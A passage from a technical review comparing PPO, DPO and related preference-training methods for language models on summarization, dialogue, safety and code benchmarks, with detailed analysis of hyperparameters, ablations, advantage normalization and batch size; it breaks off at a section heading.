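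*REBEL* also measured reward and KL distance, so its results can be compared with the film-review experiment, where DPO had earned more reward than PPO at every distance. With the 1.4B model, PPO earned more. Its average reward was 1.74 and DPO's was 0.10, both at a KL of about 29. The test favours PPO somewhat, because the reward came from the learned reward model that PPO had trained on, whereas the film reviews had a ground-truth reward. With the 2.8B model, DPO matched PPO's reward, but at a KL of 64, compared with 27 for PPO. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) had found a smaller gap on TL;DR, where DPO's KL was 25% higher than that of a new online method at the same reward.

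### How much of the lead comes from DPO's settings?

The 25-point gaps in *Beyond RLHF* come from very unequal training runs. PPO took about two and a half days on four GPUs and learned from a million samples, while DPO took about three hours and saw each preference pair once. More passes might not have helped DPO, which can overfit a fixed set of pairs, but the paper reports no such test.

The choice of β is a bigger concern. *Beyond RLHF* trained DPO only with β = 0.05, and *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* used the same value. Huang and colleagues chose it to match their PPO runs, which is reasonable in theory because the two methods share an objective. But Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 on this task, ten times as high, and a learning rate a third as large. The later DPO models were therefore much less constrained to stay close to the SFT model, and in *Beyond RLHF* their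 KL from it was more than twice PPO's.

Some evidence suggests that drift wasn't the main problem. PMLE, a new method in *Beyond RLHF*, learns from the same pairs as DPO but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples, as Song and colleagues had proposed. It cut the KL roughly in half at both model sizes, but its win rate was only 2 to 3 points higher than DPO's. PMLE's loss also differs from DPO's in other ways, so this doesn't settle how DPO would have performed with a higher β.

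These studies also share much of their method. *Beyond RLHF* built on Huang and colleagues' code and took most of its settings from their work, *REBEL*, and Song and colleagues. If the shared method suits PPO better than DPO, several papers will have the same bias. *REBEL*, *Beyond RLHF* and *Back to Basics* also all relied on GPT-4 to judge the summaries, so none of them provides human judgments comparable to those in the 2023 human study.

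### Simpler methods that also use fresh samples

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models, because the destructive updates it was designed to prevent are rare in a model that has already been pretrained and fine-tuned. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch.

Their alternative was REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The model writes a response, and the program subtracts a baseline from the response's reward. The difference determines how much to raise or lower the probability of the whole response. REINFORCE has no clipping, and it needs no value model because a running average of past rewards can serve as the baseline.

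A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has the model write several responses to each prompt. Each response's baseline is the average reward of the others. If four summaries of a post receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of +4, and the worst has a baseline of about 3.7 and an advantage of about −2.7.

The researchers also tested RAFT, in which the model generates several responses and is then fine-tuned on the one the reward model scores highest. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so RAFT isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Win rates for dialogue are against the preferred replies in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

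| Method | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

On TL;DR, every method that trained on fresh samples beat DPO, though PPO's margin was insignificant. RLOO with four samples led DPO by 11 points. Some of that lead may come from tuning, since the paper lists a search over three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT and two for PPO, but no search for DPO. RAFT also led DPO by more than 6 points, which is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning because RAFT only trains the model to imitate its own best samples.

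DPO did much better on dialogue, beating PPO by 10 points with Pythia and 30 with Llama. With Llama, it was nearly level with RLOO. PPO's Llama result looks like a failed baseline, because its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 104.4 for DPO and 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model wrote one nine-word sentence and the DPO model wrote five repetitive ones. GPT-4 chose the more helpful reply, with no instruction to favour brevity.

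PPO's settings explain part of this failure. Setting λ to 1 and removing the clipping raised its win rate with Llama from 32.0% to 52.3%. Most of that gain probably came from the change in λ, because in separate runs on the same task, PPO's reward fell as λ was lowered below 1, while removing the clipping made little difference. The improved version still trailed DPO by almost 10 points.

*MA-RLHF* (2024) found the same split between tasks with Gemma-2B, a small Google model. DPO did no better than PPO on TL;DR but beat it on the dialogue data. RLOO performed about as well as PPO on TL;DR in that study, so the 10-point advantage that Ahmadian and colleagues found for RLOO may partly reflect a mediocre PPO implementation.

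The other TL;DR studies also suggest that PPO can be replaced without much loss. *REBEL* tested iterative DPO, in which the current model generates new pairs of responses and a reward model labels them. Iterative DPO closed half of the gap between DPO and PPO at 1.4B and about two-thirds at 2.8B.

In *Beyond RLHF*, DPO and PMLE learned what people prefer only from the original pairs. They won 47% to 49% of comparisons at 2.8B and 56% to 59% at 6.9B. PPO, REBEL and preference distillation all used a reward model to score fresh samples, and they won 71% to 74% at 2.8B and 82% to 84% at 6.9B. REBEL and preference distillation use simple regression-style losses, with no value model or clipping, yet both were within 2 points of PPO. These three methods all had both a reward model and fresh samples, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

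## What did Xu and colleagues find when they retuned PPO for dialogue, safety and code?

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on four tasks: general dialogue, dialogue that includes unsafe requests, and two collections of programming problems. PPO did better than ordinary DPO wherever they ran both. Its lead was modest in general dialogue and much larger in competitive programming, where the DPO model solved no problems.

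Their PPO used large batches, normalized advantages and a reference model that was slowly updated toward the policy. They also ran iterative DPO, which uses fresh samples and an external source of reward, as PPO does, but keeps DPO's loss. Comparing PPO with iterative DPO is therefore more informative than comparing it with ordinary DPO.

| Task | Model | What DPO learned from | PPO's reward | Measure |
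|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | Llama 2 7B | The dataset's preference pairs | Learned reward model | Score from a separate reward model; GPT-4 and human judgments |
| SafeRLHF (safety) | Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B | The dataset's preference pairs | Learned reward model | Helpfulness, harmfulness and safety rate, from published scoring models |
| APPS (code) | Code Llama, up to 34B | Iterative DPO only, on the model's own programs | Test cases | pass@5 |
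| CodeContests (code) | Code Llama 34B | Correct and incorrect programs supplied by the dataset | Test cases | 10@1k |

The two dialogue tasks compare DPO and PPO in the usual way, because DPO and PPO's reward model could learn from the same kind of labelled pairs. In the code tasks, PPO could run every program the model generated and train on whether it passed, which ordinary DPO could not do.

### Dialogue

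HH-RLHF is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model for it in 2023, so this experiment provides a comparison that the original DPO paper lacked.

After training, a reward model that PPO had not trained on scored the replies. PPO averaged 0.718, iterative DPO 0.678 and DPO 0.611. These scores have no natural unit, so it's hard to say whether the 0.107 gap between PPO and DPO is large. But the order is informative, as is the fact that iterative DPO closed a little over 60% of that gap without PPO's value model or clipping.

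The scoring model wasn't completely independent of the task. The model card for OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists a tenth of Anthropic's preference data among its training sets. The scoring model may share some mistakes with the reward model that PPO optimized, and both would then overrate a policy that exploited those mistakes. Using a separate scoring model is still a better test than scoring PPO with its own reward model, as *REBEL* did for summaries.

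PPO also did better in direct comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. Human raters preferred PPO by 45% to 29%. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of GPT-4's judgments and 61% of the human ones. DPO had led by about as much in the 2023 human study of Reddit summaries, where it beat PPO in 58% of judgments.

It also differs greatly from what Ahmadian and colleagues found on the same dataset, where their standard PPO trailed DPO by 30 points with Llama-7B and did much better once they set λ to 1 and removed the clipping. Xu and colleagues used λ = 1 but kept the clipping. The two studies used different base models and judged the replies differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, a reader who saw only one study would form a firm and possibly wrong view of PPO.

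### Safety

The SafeRLHF data come from *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose labellers compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A single preference label usually mixes the two. The researchers then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a "cost model" on the harmlessness judgments.

The cost model is a Bradley–Terry model that *Safe RLHF* also trained on labels for whether each reply was safe. These labels fix a zero point, which ordinary reward scores lack, so that unsafe replies should score above zero and safe ones below. The cost model can therefore classify a single reply as well as rank two.

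Xu and colleagues used these published models as judges. They reported a helpfulness score, a harmfulness score and a safety rate, which is the share of replies that count as safe. The safety rate isn't enough by itself, because a model could achieve a perfect rate by refusing every request.

On this benchmark, PPO's replies were more helpful than those of DPO or iterative DPO, its closest competitor. Iterative DPO matched or beat PPO on safety, so PPO's advantage over it was staying helpful while becoming safe.

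Ordinary DPO's results changed substantially when the researchers kept the algorithm the same and changed its inputs.

| DPO run | Safety rate |
|---|---|
| Starting from an SFT model trained on Alpaca | 55.4% |
| Starting from a model with further SFT on the safety data | 71.8% |
| The same starting model, with filtered preference pairs | 95.8% |

Alpaca is a general set of instructions and replies from Stanford, unrelated to SafeRLHF. In the first run, DPO therefore learned from pairs of replies that its reference model would seldom have written. Training could lower the loss by shifting the probabilities of those replies while also changing how the model behaved on the replies it tended to write, and the data would not correct those changes.

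For the second run, the researchers gave the model an extra round of supervised fine-tuning on the safety dataset before starting DPO, which raised the safety rate by 16 points. Part of the gain may come from imitation, since a model trained on safe replies should be safer before DPO begins. But the extra fine-tuning also brings the reference model closer to the data.

Rafailov and colleagues had recommended almost exactly this for pairs that some other model wrote. The 55.4% therefore belongs to a DPO run that skipped a step in the original recipe, and 71.8% is a fairer figure for DPO as its inventors described it. (Someone who downloads a preference dataset and applies DPO to whatever chat model is at hand will be in the first situation, so the lower number isn't irrelevant.)

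The filtering removed pairs in which both replies were unsafe or both were safe. When both were unsafe, one was still labelled "preferred", so DPO would train the model to favour an unsafe reply. Pairs of safe replies gave no information about how to avoid harm. Each remaining pair contained one safe reply and one unsafe reply.

This produced the 95.8%, but Xu and colleagues warned that the filter also threw away good data and made the model less helpful. If two replies are both safe, the better one is probably better because it answers the question well, so removing those pairs takes away examples the model could use to learn to do that.

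In the main benchmark table, the DPO result for Llama 2 comes from the filtered data, while the PPO result comes from an unfiltered run that started from the Alpaca model. The table therefore shows DPO's safest configuration but not its most helpful one, so some of PPO's lead in helpfulness must be due to the filter. PPO, however, had the less suitable starting model. The comparison isn't like for like, since each method had a disadvantage, but it suggests that PPO was much less sensitive to its starting model. That would make sense, because the reward model scores any reply the policy writes, including replies unlike any in the preference pairs.

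Iterative DPO supports this reading. The researchers ran it for four rounds, using a trained reward model to score the replies. With the same loss that had given 55.4% on the original pairs, it matched or beat PPO on safety. The pairs now compared the model's own replies, so bad behavior learned in one round could appear among the rejected replies in the next. It was still less helpful than PPO, so fresh pairs didn't remove the whole difference.

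Based on these runs, Xu and colleagues advise DPO users to do an extra round of SFT on the accepted answers, annotate carefully, and keep generating and labelling new answers. The last step gives up much of DPO's appeal, because the team then needs a reward model and has to generate text repeatedly. It still avoids the value model and most of PPO's settings.

### Programming problems from APPS

For code, the researchers could replace the learned reward with a direct check of the program's output. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) introduced a dataset of 10,000 problems from programming websites, with test cases and human-written solutions. Its test set has 1,000 introductory problems, 3,000 at job-interview level and 1,000 at competition level. A program counts as a solution if it produces the right output on every test case.

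The models came from Code Llama, Meta's family of language models for programming. The 34B model solved the following shares of introductory problems within five attempts:

| Method | Introductory pass@5, Code Llama 34B |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% |

PPO gained almost 6 points over the SFT model, or 58 problems out of 1,000. Iterative DPO lost more than 4.

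The table has no row for ordinary DPO because APPS supplies correct solutions without matching incorrect ones, and so has no ready-made preference pairs. Iterative DPO used pairs of programs that the model itself generated, labelled using the test cases.

With DPO, the model got worse at the coding task, even though the programs came from the model in training and the labels came from tests instead of a fallible reward model. Based on the safety result, I would have expected DPO to do well under these conditions. Stale data and a bad reward model are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the decline.

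The result also depended on model size. At 7B, PPO did not beat SFT, possibly because a small model rarely writes a program that passes, so PPO has few successes to reinforce. Both this result and iterative DPO's safety rate seem to conflict with Xu and colleagues' claim in the abstract that PPO surpassed other alignment methods "in all cases".

Incorrect programs can pass the APPS tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, picked 50 APPS problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one solution to each. They judged 60% of these solutions to be wrong, even though they had passed the tests. The model had 10,000 attempts at each problem. The rate is probably lower for pass@5, because five attempts give far fewer chances for a wrong program to pass.

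Even so, a reward based on APPS tests is an imperfect measure of correctness. PPO trains on programs that pass by luck as if they were correct, and the evaluation uses the same sort of tests, so some of the 6-point gain could come from getting better at passing weak tests. The other code benchmark has much stronger tests.

### Competitive programming in CodeContests

Li and colleagues built CodeContests to train and test AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions. They generated extra test cases by altering existing inputs and dropped evaluation problems with too few tests. In their manual check, the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%. The dataset has 13,328 problems for training, 117 for validation and 165 for the final test.

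The measure here is 10@1k, which imitates contest rules. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, and at most 10 of those that pass the public example tests are then run on the hidden tests.

| Model | 10@1k, test set |
|---|---|
| AlphaCode 41B with clustering | 16.4% |
| Code Llama 34B, SFT | 15.2% |
| Code Llama 34B, DPO | 0% |
| Code Llama 34B, PPO | 22.4% |

On a test set of this size, PPO's 22.4% is about 37 problems and the SFT model's 15.2% is about 25. Iterative DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO, but both scored below the SFT model.

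Xu and colleagues presented the PPO result as a new state of the art, ahead of AlphaCode. That holds for the test set at 1,000 samples. On the validation problems, AlphaCode scored higher, at 21.0% to PPO's 19.7%, according to figures collected in *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). AlphaCode also reached 29.6% on the test set when it could write 100,000 programs per problem. Code Llama came out in 2023, well after the test problems appeared online, so its pretraining data may have included some of them. None of this affects the comparison between PPO, SFT and DPO, which all used the same base model.

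The record didn't last long. Gehring and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 3.1 models that could revise their programs after receiving the results of the example tests. The 70B model solved 40.1% of the test problems with at most three attempts at each. Before PPO, it solved 27.5%, which was more than Code Llama solved with PPO and 1,000 attempts, so the choice of base model can evidently matter more than the training method.

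Gehring and colleagues' results confirm that PPO can improve a code model when its reward comes from tests, and show that the gain depends on how many attempts the model gets. When the 70B model could write 100 programs per problem and submit 10 of them, PPO raised its score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues think that reinforcement learning makes a model's programs less varied, which matters more when it can try many times. They didn't train a DPO model, so we can't tell from their study how DPO would have done.

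### Why did DPO solve nothing?

DPO's score of 0% needs a different kind of explanation from a score of 12% or 14%, because training destroyed an ability the model already had. The SFT model solved about 25 problems, and if DPO had merely failed to learn from the preference pairs, it should have solved roughly as many.

The training pairs may partly explain DPO's poor results on CodeContests. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs that people had submitted in real competitions. Each training problem has an average of 281 Python programs, 47% of them correct, which is enough for almost 20,000 different pairs. But because people wrote these programs, DPO was learning from examples that its own model might never have produced, much as it had in the first safety run.

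DPO's loss can also easily do damage on code, because it lets both responses in a preference pair become less likely, and programs are long. If training makes every token 2% less likely, a 500-token program becomes about 24,000 times less likely. The lost probability moves to other strings, most of which are not working programs.

A correct program and an incorrect one may also be nearly identical, since, as Li and colleagues point out, changing one character can completely alter what a program does. DPO then raises the probability of long stretches of code in one program while lowering the probability of the same code in the other, and only a few tokens carry useful signal. These mechanisms could explain the collapse, but we can't tell from the benchmark result alone which of them caused it.

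PPO's conditions on code were much more favourable:

- It learned from programs that it had just written, and the tests told it whether each one worked.
- It trained for 16 epochs, while DPO trained for one.
- The researchers kept the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation problems.

The difference in epochs can't explain the 0%, even though it looks like the most blatant unfairness in the comparison. DPO had already ruined the model after a single pass, and 15 more passes over the same pairs would hardly have repaired it. Stopping early is a sensible precaution because DPO can overfit a fixed set of pairs. If anything, the model needed a higher β, to hold it near the SFT model, or a lower learning rate. Xu and colleagues did vary β and the batch size in their DPO experiments, so they made some effort to find settings that worked.

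A more serious problem is that the training programs came from different sources. Ordinary DPO used human submissions, while PPO used freshly tested programs from the model itself. The two runs therefore differ in algorithm, data and reward, and the 22-point gap between them can't be credited to any one of these. Iterative DPO is the better comparison because it also used the model's own programs and test results. It still did worse than SFT on both code benchmarks, which is the strongest evidence in the paper that DPO's loss itself hurt performance on these tasks.

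In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues concluded that DPO "usually fails" on hard tasks such as code generation. Later work suggests that this was too sweeping. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) started from a 7B DeepSeek coding model, had it write solutions to APPS problems, and used test cases to sort them into preference pairs. DPO on these pairs neither raised nor lowered the overall score from supervised fine-tuning, and further rounds with new problems brought small gains.

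*Afterburner* (2025) trained models to make programs run faster, using feedback from executing them. DPO beat supervised fine-tuning but lost to GRPO, a relative of PPO that learns from fresh samples and replaces the value model with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. The DPO model improved its programs over the first few rounds of revision, then tended to level off. The researchers' explanation was that it had exhausted the preferences it learned from a fixed dataset.

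## How much did advantage normalization, batch size and a moving reference model contribute?

Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's strong results to normalized advantages, large batches and a moving reference model. On programming problems, PPO damaged the model without these settings and clearly improved it with them. In dialogue, the settings made very little difference, and PPO beat DPO even without them.

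### Adding the settings one by one

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of these settings with an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method step by step. They started with PPO using a batch size of 64, raw advantages and a fixed reference model. They then normalized the advantages, enlarged the batch (their default is 512 responses) and let the reference model move, keeping each change when they made the next.

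| Training | Dialogue score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

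The dialogue score comes from the OpenAssistant reward model. The code results are for the 34B model, measured by pass@5 on APPS and pass@1k on CodeContests.

The ablation doesn't separately test two choices that could have made this PPO stronger. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1, which had made a large difference to Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO in dialogue, and they normalized the value model's targets as well as the advantages. Their baseline may therefore have been better than the PPO that other researchers were running at the time.

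### Which change mattered most?

On introductory APPS problems, advantage normalization added 20.1 percentage points, the larger batch 4.2 and the moving reference model 2.1. Yet Xu and colleagues wrote that the large batch helped most, especially for code.

Both rankings are defensible, depending on whether gains are measured from baseline PPO or from the model before PPO. Baseline PPO cut the model's introductory score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalization brought it back to 38.1%, and only the larger batch and the moving reference model raised it above the score before PPO.

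The results are similar across all 5,000 APPS test problems. The SFT model solved about 728 and baseline PPO about 263. Adding advantage normalization, then a larger batch, then a moving reference model raised PPO's total to 769, 936 and 1,075. The final model solved 812 more problems than baseline PPO, 506 of them (62%) because of normalization. It solved 347 more than the SFT model, of which normalization contributed 41, the larger batch 167 and the moving reference 139.

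So advantage normalization was the most important repair, and batch size brought the largest improvement over the SFT model that PPO started from. Improvement over the SFT model matters most to someone deciding whether PPO is worth running at all.

The CodeContests results are much noisier. They evidently come from the 117 validation problems, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/117. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 14 and baseline PPO solved 9. The three additions raised the total to 18, then 23, then 25.

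With 10 attempts, the order is different. The SFT model solved one problem, baseline PPO solved five, and the versions with the additions solved eight, six and eight. Baseline PPO therefore improved the model's results with 10 attempts but worsened them with a thousand. This would happen if training made its programs more reliable but less varied, as Gehring and colleagues suggested for their own PPO models. Adding the larger batch lowered the count from eight to six, but differences of two or three problems are too small to rank the changes.

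Even on APPS, the smaller gains are uncertain. With 1,000 introductory problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 2.1-point gain from the moving reference model could easily be due to chance. Its 3.4-point gain on the 3,000 interview problems is less likely to be chance. But Xu and colleagues report one result per configuration, without repeating the training, and two PPO runs with identical settings can produce different scores.

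A more basic problem is that the ablation adds the settings in only one order. Three on/off settings make eight combinations, and the ablation covers four. For example, it has no run with a large batch and no normalization. If a large batch alone would have brought the baseline back to 38%, normalization would look much less important, because it would have had little left to repair.

### PPO was already ahead in dialogue

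In dialogue, baseline PPO scored 0.706, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO. The three additions together raised PPO's score by only 0.012, so almost 90% of its final lead over DPO existed before Xu and colleagues made any of their recommended changes.

Some of the remaining 0.012 may be noise. The moving reference added 0.002, which is less than the 0.004 difference between DPO's scores on the full dataset in two tables of the same paper (0.611 and 0.615). But an average reward score can hide improvements that people would notice. Neither human raters nor GPT-4 compared the baseline with the final version, so we don't know whether the additions changed the win rate.

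The strength of the KL penalty, β, mattered more than all three additions. In dialogue, PPO scored about 0.72 with β at 0.05 or 0.1, but only 0.629 with β at 0.2, barely above DPO. DPO's score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 over the same range of β. A team that happened to pick 0.2 would have concluded that the two methods were about equal, even with large batches, normalized advantages and a moving reference model.

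Other dialogue experiments also suggest that PPO can work without large batches or a moving reference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using batches of 128 and a fixed reference model. On English prompts meant to elicit harmful replies, human raters preferred the PPO model to its SFT counterpart by 62% to 5%. On ordinary requests for help, they preferred it by 44% to 30%. The study didn't include a DPO model, so it shows only that PPO can improve a dialogue model without these settings.

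At least one PPO baseline that lost to DPO already used large batches. In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO with batches of 1,024 samples and normalized rewards, and DPO still did better, so a small batch size wasn't what held PPO back there.

The result on APPS did depend on the additions. Iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, nearly twice as many as baseline PPO, and was also far ahead on the interview and competition problems. Once Xu and colleagues normalized the advantages, PPO outperformed iterative DPO at all three levels. A team using baseline PPO would therefore have reported that DPO's loss function was better for code, and one extra line of normalization would have reversed that conclusion.

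This has a precedent from when PPO was the new method and its rival was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that puts a hard limit on how far each update can move the policy. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined the two. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the result, much of the improvement credited to PPO may have come from small changes in the code around the core algorithm.

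Such details don't always have the same effect on a new task, however. One change that Engstrom and colleagues studied was reward scaling, which divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. When Zheng and colleagues tried it in dialogue, PPO trained much the same with and without it.

### How normalization can rescue a run

Suppose that 3 of the 64 programs in a batch pass their tests. A pass earns a reward of 10 and a failure earns 0, as in the APPS runs. To keep the arithmetic simple, take the reward itself as the advantage and ignore the value model and the KL penalty. The average is then about 0.47 and the standard deviation about 2.1. Normalization subtracts the average from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation:

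- pass: (10 − 0.47) / 2.1 ≈ +4.5
- failure: (0 − 0.47) / 2.1 ≈ −0.22

With normalization, training still strongly raises the probability of the passing programs, and now slightly lowers the probability of each failing program. Normalization also keeps the typical size of an advantage the same in every batch. If 30 of the 64 programs had passed, each passing program would have an advantage of about +1.1 and each failing program about −0.9.

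In a real run, the value model should already provide a suitable baseline to subtract from each reward. But its predictions can be badly wrong, especially early in training. If it overestimates every program's reward by 2, every advantage is 2 too low. PPO then lowers the probability of most of what the language model writes, including good code in programs that failed because of one mistake. Subtracting the batch's average advantage removes any error that all the programs share.

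This could explain why baseline PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model. Xu and colleagues say only that normalization stabilizes training, and they report no measurements of the value model's errors.

Their learning rate may have made the baseline especially fragile, because a few misleading batches can do more damage at a higher rate. They trained the policy at 0.00001, about three times the rate Huang and colleagues used for summaries and twenty times the rate Zheng and colleagues used for dialogue. Normalization might have helped less at a lower learning rate, but the ablation doesn't include one.

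### Normalization in other studies

Later experiments give little support to the idea that PPO generally needs normalized advantages. Zheng and colleagues had already compared several ways to keep PPO's numbers in a stable range. They found that tightly limiting the advantages worked much like limiting the rewards, and they recommended adjusting the rewards. They also warned against combining several such adjustments, because changes to the advantages and to the value model's loss could conflict.

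*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's first reasoning model, has the clearest null result on advantage normalization, although the model was trained with GRPO rather than PPO. The researchers tried normalizing advantages over each small training batch, over the responses to each prompt, and not at all. The choice made no significant difference to the model's test scores or to how fast its responses grew longer.

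This conflicts less with the APPS result than it seems to. GRPO always subtracts the average reward of the responses to the same prompt, so the runs that *Magistral* counts as unnormalized left out only the division by the standard deviation. In PPO, normalization also subtracts the batch average, which protects against a bad value model, but GRPO has no value model. The two results are compatible if subtracting the average produced most of the gain on APPS.

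Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) went further in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, whose method, like PPO, has a value model. They argued that normalizing advantages across a batch is harmful. They point out that as a policy approaches the best it can do, its advantages should shrink towards zero so that the updates fade out. Normalization prevents this by scaling the advantages back to a standard deviation of one. If the remaining advantages have a standard deviation of only 0.02, mostly because of estimation error, normalization multiplies that noise by 50. Subtracting the average can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one, so that training discourages a response that was better than expected.

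Qi and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Training on so few easy problems should bring the reward close to its maximum, and if it doesn't, that points to a fault in the optimization. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same and improved the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition not in the training data. In a larger experiment with about 40,300 problems, removing it brought only a modest gain, which they think was because training hadn't yet converged.

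Conditions on APPS were nearly the opposite. Code Llama failed most of the problems, so passes were rare and the value model had a lot to learn. In the worked example above, normalization more than halves the advantage of a pass, from 10 to 4.5. In the test on 1,460 easy problems, the model solved nearly all of them, and normalization magnified any remaining errors. Normalization may well help early in a difficult run and hurt near the end of an easy one.

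Qi and colleagues also found that advantage normalization and large batches were not enough to keep PPO stable. Their starting configuration used both, with λ = 1 and 1,024 responses per batch, but its training reward rose and then collapsed. They fixed this by changing PPO's clipping rule. The ordinary rule limits the relative change in a token's probability, so in one batch a likely token can rise from 0.50 to 0.60 but a rare one only from 0.0010 to 0.0012. Their replacement puts the same limit on the absolute change for every token. The runs lasted 1,500 batches, or about 1,000 responses per training problem, far longer than the 16 epochs on APPS. A PPO recipe that is stable in a short run may therefore still fail in a long one.

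### Batch size and rare successes

Large batches are easiest to justify when rewards are rare, because a small batch may contain no example of a correct program. If 5% of a model's programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no passing program about 3.8% of the time, while a batch of 512 almost always contains at least one. If only 1% pass, more than half of all batches of 64 contain none, compared with about 0.6% of batches of 512.

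PPO computes each update from a mini-batch, which is only part of the batch. Xu and colleagues split their batches of 512 into four mini-batches of 128. If they also split the batches of 64 into four, each update used 16 programs. At a 5% pass rate, 44% of those updates would have had no passing program to learn from.

A small batch also makes normalization less reliable. If only one program in a batch of 64 passes, it gets a normalized advantage of +7.9. If five pass, each gets +3.4. A program's influence on the model therefore depends heavily on how many others in the batch pass. In a batch of 512, chance usually moves the figure only between about +4.0 and +4.8. The benefit of normalization therefore probably depends on the batch size, which is another reason not to read the steps of the ablation as separate effects.

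The APPS results fit this account. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the batch, the number of solved problems rose by 11% at the introductory level, 28% at the interview level and 63% at the competition level. The benefit was proportionally largest where successes were rarest. (This is suggestive rather than decisive, since the gain at the competition level was only about 29 problems.)

In dialogue, by contrast, a reward model gives every reply its own score, so a batch of 64 contains 64 informative scores, and no batch can consist entirely of failures. The larger batch left the dialogue score unchanged at 0.716.

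Xu and colleagues also varied the batch size for a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and found that larger batches gave better results at every level of difficulty. They warn that a batch size of 64 can make the model worse than the SFT model, and cite a score of 33.7% on introductory problems. But they report the same score for the 13B SFT model in their main results, so either the small batch did no harm in this case or one of the figures is in the wrong place.

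Some of the same researchers later repeated the test on mathematics. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct using PPO, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when it always picks the most likely token (temperature 0) and when it samples tokens (temperature 1).

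| Questions × solutions per question | Batch size | Likeliest token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO | – | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| 1,024 × 1 | 1,024 | 29.1% | 24.7% |
| 2,048 × 1 | 2,048 | 29.0% | 25.4% |
| 8,192 × 1 | 8,192 | 30.1% | 25.8% |
| 2,048 × 4 | 8,192 | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| 1,024 × 8 | 8,192 | 30.6% | 27.1% |

Making the batch eight times larger raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points when the model always picked the most likely token (greedy decoding), and by 1.1 to 2.4 points when it sampled. Even the smallest batch gave most of PPO's total improvement. For a 7B model, increasing the batch from 8,192 to 32,768 solutions raised greedy accuracy from 59.1% to 60.1% and left sampled accuracy almost unchanged.

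This is a much smaller effect than on APPS, but the smallest batch in this experiment, 1,024, was twice the size of the "large" batch in the APPS ablation. The 1.5B model solved about 17% of the test problems before PPO. If it solved training problems at a similar rate, a batch of 1,024 would contain around 170 correct solutions. The results suggest that increasing the batch size helps less once a batch contains plenty of correct solutions, but they don't show what would have happened with a batch of 64.

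Gao and colleagues also found that the makeup of a batch matters. With the total fixed at 8,192 solutions, eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions gave a sampled accuracy 1.2 points higher than one solution to each of 8,192 questions. A likely reason is that several attempts at the same question help separate good solutions from easy questions. An easy question could explain a single right answer, but not why one attempt succeeded when seven others failed.

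*Magistral* reports a similar plateau with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model learned about equally fast per prompt across several large batch sizes, as long as each batch was used for a single update. Splitting a batch into more than two mini-batches lowered performance, and training became less stable with batches of 1,024 responses or fewer.

That instability may be specific to Mistral's training system, which always had 4,096 responses in progress. With a batch size of 1,024, the policy could go through about four rounds of updates before the model finished a typical response, so part of the response came from an outdated version of the policy. Stale data probably caused the trouble with small batches as much as noise did, so Mistral's result doesn't independently confirm the APPS result.

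I think the evidence supports avoiding very small batches when success is rare. It doesn't support the view that larger batches keep improving PPO, or that batch size explains PPO's lead in dialogue.

### What a moving reference changes

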